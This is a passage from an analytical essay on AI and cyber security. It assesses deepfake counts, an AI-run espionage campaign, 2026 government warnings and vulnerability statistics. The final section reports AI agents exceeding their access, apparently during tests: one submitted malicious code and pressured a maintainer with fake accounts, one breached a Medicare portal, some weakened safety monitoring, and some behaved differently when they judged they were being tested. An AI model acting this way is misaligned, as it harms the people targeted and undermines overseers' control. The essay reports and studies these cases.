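Their opponents can point to harms that such counts miss. Fact-checkers seldom see private messages. A count of deepfakes also leaves out false claims that a real picture is fake, such as Donald Trump's claim in August 2024 that a photograph of a crowd at a Kamala Harris rally was AI-generated. In December 2024 the American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, reported finding sexual deepfakes of 26 members of the US Congress, 25 of them women. These images may drive women out of politics without changing any particular election result. The 2018 report mentioned sexual deepfakes, but mainly as an early sign that people would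 stop trusting video.

Low counts could also be due to defences. Meta refused about 590,000 requests for AI images of the American candidates in the month before the vote. We don't know how many of those requests came from people who wanted to deceive anyone, or how many people then used another company's tool.

None of these studies measured votes. Suppose 20,000 people receive a fake call and 1 per cent of them stay at home as a result. The candidate loses 200 votes, which matters only in a very close race. In Slovakia in 2023, a fake recording of a party leader apparently discussing how to rig the election spread two days before the vote. His party lost by about five percentage points, but nobody has shown that the recording changed the result. Deepfakes did appear in elections, as forecast, but there is little evidence that they decided major elections in 2024, as some feared. A low count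 still doesn't rule out that a single well-timed fake will decide a close election.

### An espionage campaign run mostly by AI

In November 2025 Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, which described a group that had used the company's Claude model against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic believed the Chinese state sponsored the group, which broke into a small number of its targets. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign.

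Security researchers raised several doubts, some of which Ars Technica collected in *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025). Anthropic had not published the technical traces that other companies would need to check its account or look for the same intruders. The attackers mostly used standard, freely available tools, and few of their attempts succeeded. Some critics pointed out that Anthropic gains if customers and governments think its models are powerful. China denied involvement in the attack.

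In its account of the spying, Anthropic reported that Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the attackers had to check its results. A company that only wanted to advertise its model would probably have left these errors out.

The figure of 80 to 90 per cent is also easy to misread, because the work AI saves depends on which steps it does. Suppose a campaign has 100 steps and AI does 90 of them. If every step would take a person an hour, the human work falls from 100 hours to 10, and the same team could run ten campaigns in the time one used to take. But if the ten remaining steps take five hours each, the work falls only from 140 hours to 50, and the team could run fewer than three.

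Later cases make the report harder to dismiss as a one-off. In November 2026, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (Kris B, Ellen T and Chismon, 2026), a post from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, described attacks with "agentic offensive frameworks", software that lets AI agents carry out an intrusion. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, writes that one such framework, Artex, was reportedly behind an October attack on the European Commission. The FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups use Artex.

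These attackers often run cheap open models, according to the NCSC. Anthropic could describe the 2025 campaign in detail because the attackers used Claude on Anthropic's computers. When attackers run an open model on their own machines, no AI company has a record of what they did. If more attackers switch to open models, reports from AI companies could show misuse falling while it is actually rising.

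### The warning of June 2026

On 22 June 2026 the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, jointly forecast that the most advanced AI models would transform both attack and defence. They wrote, "The timeline is not years, it is months."

This is mainly a capability forecast. The agencies also said that AI was already making attacks faster and more complex, but they gave no figures for the number of attacks or the damage. They advised disconnecting systems that don't need to be online, installing fixes sooner, replacing unsupported systems, restricting access and rehearsing for break-ins.

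In September, David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, went further and argued in *One does not simply defend agentically* (NCSC, 2026) that AI helps attackers more than defenders, at least in the short term. According to Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026), Chismon gave two main reasons. An attacker's AI system can detect at once whether an attack worked, while a defender's often can't detect whether a network has become safer. And a failed attack does the attacker little harm, while a bad fix can take down the systems it was meant to protect, so a person has to approve each action.

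The argument is persuasive for network operators but weaker for software developers, because a developer's AI system can also get a clear signal when it finds a bug. Mozilla used AI to find and fix hundreds of flaws in Firefox, then released the fixes to users, who didn't need their own AI systems to benefit.

The NCSC's annual report, published in November, said that defenders have the long-term advantage because they own the systems and can change them, but that they would have to invest to realise it. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) lists some of the planned investments, including £60 million for the first phase of a national network of defensive AI agents. The warning of a near-term rise in attacks is compatible with a long-term advantage for defenders if attackers gain first and defenders catch up later.

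The annual report also calls it "highly likely" that a ransomware attack on British critical infrastructure will use AI-powered malware by 2028, a forecast that people will be able to check. On the scale that British intelligence analysts use, this phrase means a probability of about 80 to 90 per cent. In the headline of the press release, NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026), the UK faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, with no probability given.

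### Many more patches, but how many more attacks?

When Chismon's argument appeared, software makers had been releasing fixes at record rates since June, but Martin reported no comparable rise in attacks. The figures since then have been mixed.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Published flaws (Talos) | – | up 105% in a year |
| Flaws newly added to the US list of those known to be exploited (Talos) | – | up 37% in a year |
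| Microsoft's monthly fixes (Talos) | about 100 before June 2026 | 975 in September, 1,415 in October |
| AI-assisted attacks (NCSC) | – | "a marked rise" since September, with no figure |

Google's researchers found a larger increase in exploitation, of almost 100 per cent, according to Woollacott's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026). Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. Google and Talos may have counted different events or periods, so Talos's figure of 37 per cent and Google's could both be right.

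Delay is one explanation for the apparent calm. Attackers take time to adopt new tools, and the flaws they exploit take time to appear on lists of exploited flaws. Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, reports that in the first half of 2026 the median time from a flaw's publication to its appearance on the security company VulnCheck's own list was 80 days. At that rate, about half of the flaws published in mid-September that will eventually be listed would still have been missing from the list in early December.

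Microsoft's figures have a similar problem. Attackers had exploited one of the 1,415 flaws it fixed in October, but Talos reported that count on 13 October, the day Microsoft released the fixes. The count therefore leaves out anyone who later studied the fixes and attacked users who hadn't installed them yet, which AI has made much easier.

Successful defence is another explanation. VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity found that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws found with AI's help. Those 14 included only one of the 126 published flaws from Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme to find flaws in important software. The number of flaws exploited within a month of publication stayed at about 200 per half-year, even as the number of published flaws rose. Garrity concluded that AI was more likely to help defenders strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws first.

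These numbers support Garrity only in part. Fourteen out of 1,061 is 1.3 per cent, roughly the same rate as for all flaws, so a flaw that AI finds seems no safer than any other. The sample also includes only flaws that somebody reported, so it leaves out any that a criminal finds with AI and keeps secret.

Poor measurement could also hide a rise in attacks. The official US list counts distinct flaws, not attacks. Suppose criminals use each of 50 flaws to break into 20 companies, for a total of 1,000. If AI lets them break into 60 companies with each flaw, the total rises to 3,000, but the list still shows 50 flaws. Talos points out that attackers need only enough working flaws to reach their targets, and Hinton reports that more than a third of the flaws attackers currently exploit date from 2025 or earlier.

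The number of published flaws is an imperfect measure too. Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks these figures, recorded 57,883 flaws published and 674 flaws listed as exploited in the first eight months of 2026. It warns against dividing one number by the other, because more organisations can now register flaws, which raises only the first.

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) looked for a trend in AI-enabled attacks on large financial companies, which have to disclose serious breaches. Breaches fell among large organisations in general but rose by about 40 per cent in the financial sector, and no source recorded how much AI the attackers had used. The paper judged that such attacks had probably increased, but could not tell whether the harm had, and gave no classification.

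The last possibility is that the forecast was mistaken, but that depends on which forecast one means. The Five Eyes agencies didn't predict that attacks would rise as fast as patches. That expectation assumes every new flaw gives attackers a new opportunity, but an attacker who already has a way in gains little from a second one. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), published on 1 December, supports what the agencies predicted about capability. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), NCSC published it after news that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

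The NCSC's "marked rise" is the best evidence so far for delay, since it began about three months after the June warning. It is also consistent with the slower growth in new listings of exploited flaws, because the NCSC found that none of the weaknesses used in these attacks were new. But the total number of attacks may not have risen. If there are 1,000 attacks a month and the number that use AI rises from 50 to 200, the total may still be 1,000 because some criminals have switched tools. The NCSC adds that the current frameworks are noisy and easy to detect, so part of the rise could come from attacks that fail.

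Better data could help researchers tell these explanations apart. If delay is the main explanation, successful break-ins should rise over the coming months, starting with organisations that are slow to patch. If defence is working, attempts should rise while successful break-ins stay level. Researchers can see this only if companies also record failed attacks. If consistent records show both staying level through 2027, the NCSC's forecast of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents within months will have been wrong.

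### Attackers that nobody sent

Martin reports that in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests, although no criminal had told them to.

UK AISI ran one of these tests in July, with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. UK AISI reported no resulting harm. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), its researchers report that the model attacked just as often when they replayed the scenario and told it that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. When asked separately, though, the model often answered that such an attack would be harmful. In its own assessment, Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

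OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents by mid-October, according to Fortune. Information Age reported that one of its agents breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June and that the government didn't learn of it until September. ABC News described two later cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. OpenAI thought this might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

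The 2018 report doesn't cover such events, because Brundage and colleagues considered only people and organisations that use or compromise AI to harm someone's security. They left unintended harm to another field, AI safety, and cited some of its research, including *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). That paper discusses "accidents", in which a badly designed system causes harm that nobody wanted. Its examples include damage that a system does on the way to its goal, and "reward hacking", in which the system scores well without doing the task properly. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, helped to write both works.

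Other researchers had come closer to describing an attacker. Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that a system with almost any goal would tend to acquire resources and protect itself unless its designers prevented this. In *AI Control* (2023), Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues tested safety measures by assuming that the model was trying to defeat them. These warnings used terms such as "accident", "misalignment" and "loss of control", so a bank that looked only for forecasts of AI misuse could easily have missed them.

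An AI system is an attacker if it acts against the interests of its owners or the public, even without malice. We can therefore call these systems attackers without knowing whether they intended anything. The word could draw attention away from the people who connected them to the internet, but those people are still responsible for what they set up.

Whether the system adapts matters more to a forecaster. An agent that is blocked while pursuing a goal may try another route, so tests with random faults will underestimate it, just as they underestimate a human intruder.

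The entry condition doesn't apply to an agent that gains no money from breaking in, and such agents could appear long before an attack would pay. The number of incidents they cause depends on how many agents people run, what access those agents have and how often they overstep. IDC forecast 217 billion agent actions a day by 2029. If one in a billion were an unauthorised intrusion, there would be 217 intrusions a day, even if no criminals were involved. Nobody knows the true rate, and it may change with every new model. In UK AISI's replays, newer Claude models attacked less often but stated more often that they were being tested, so the results may not show how they would behave elsewhere.
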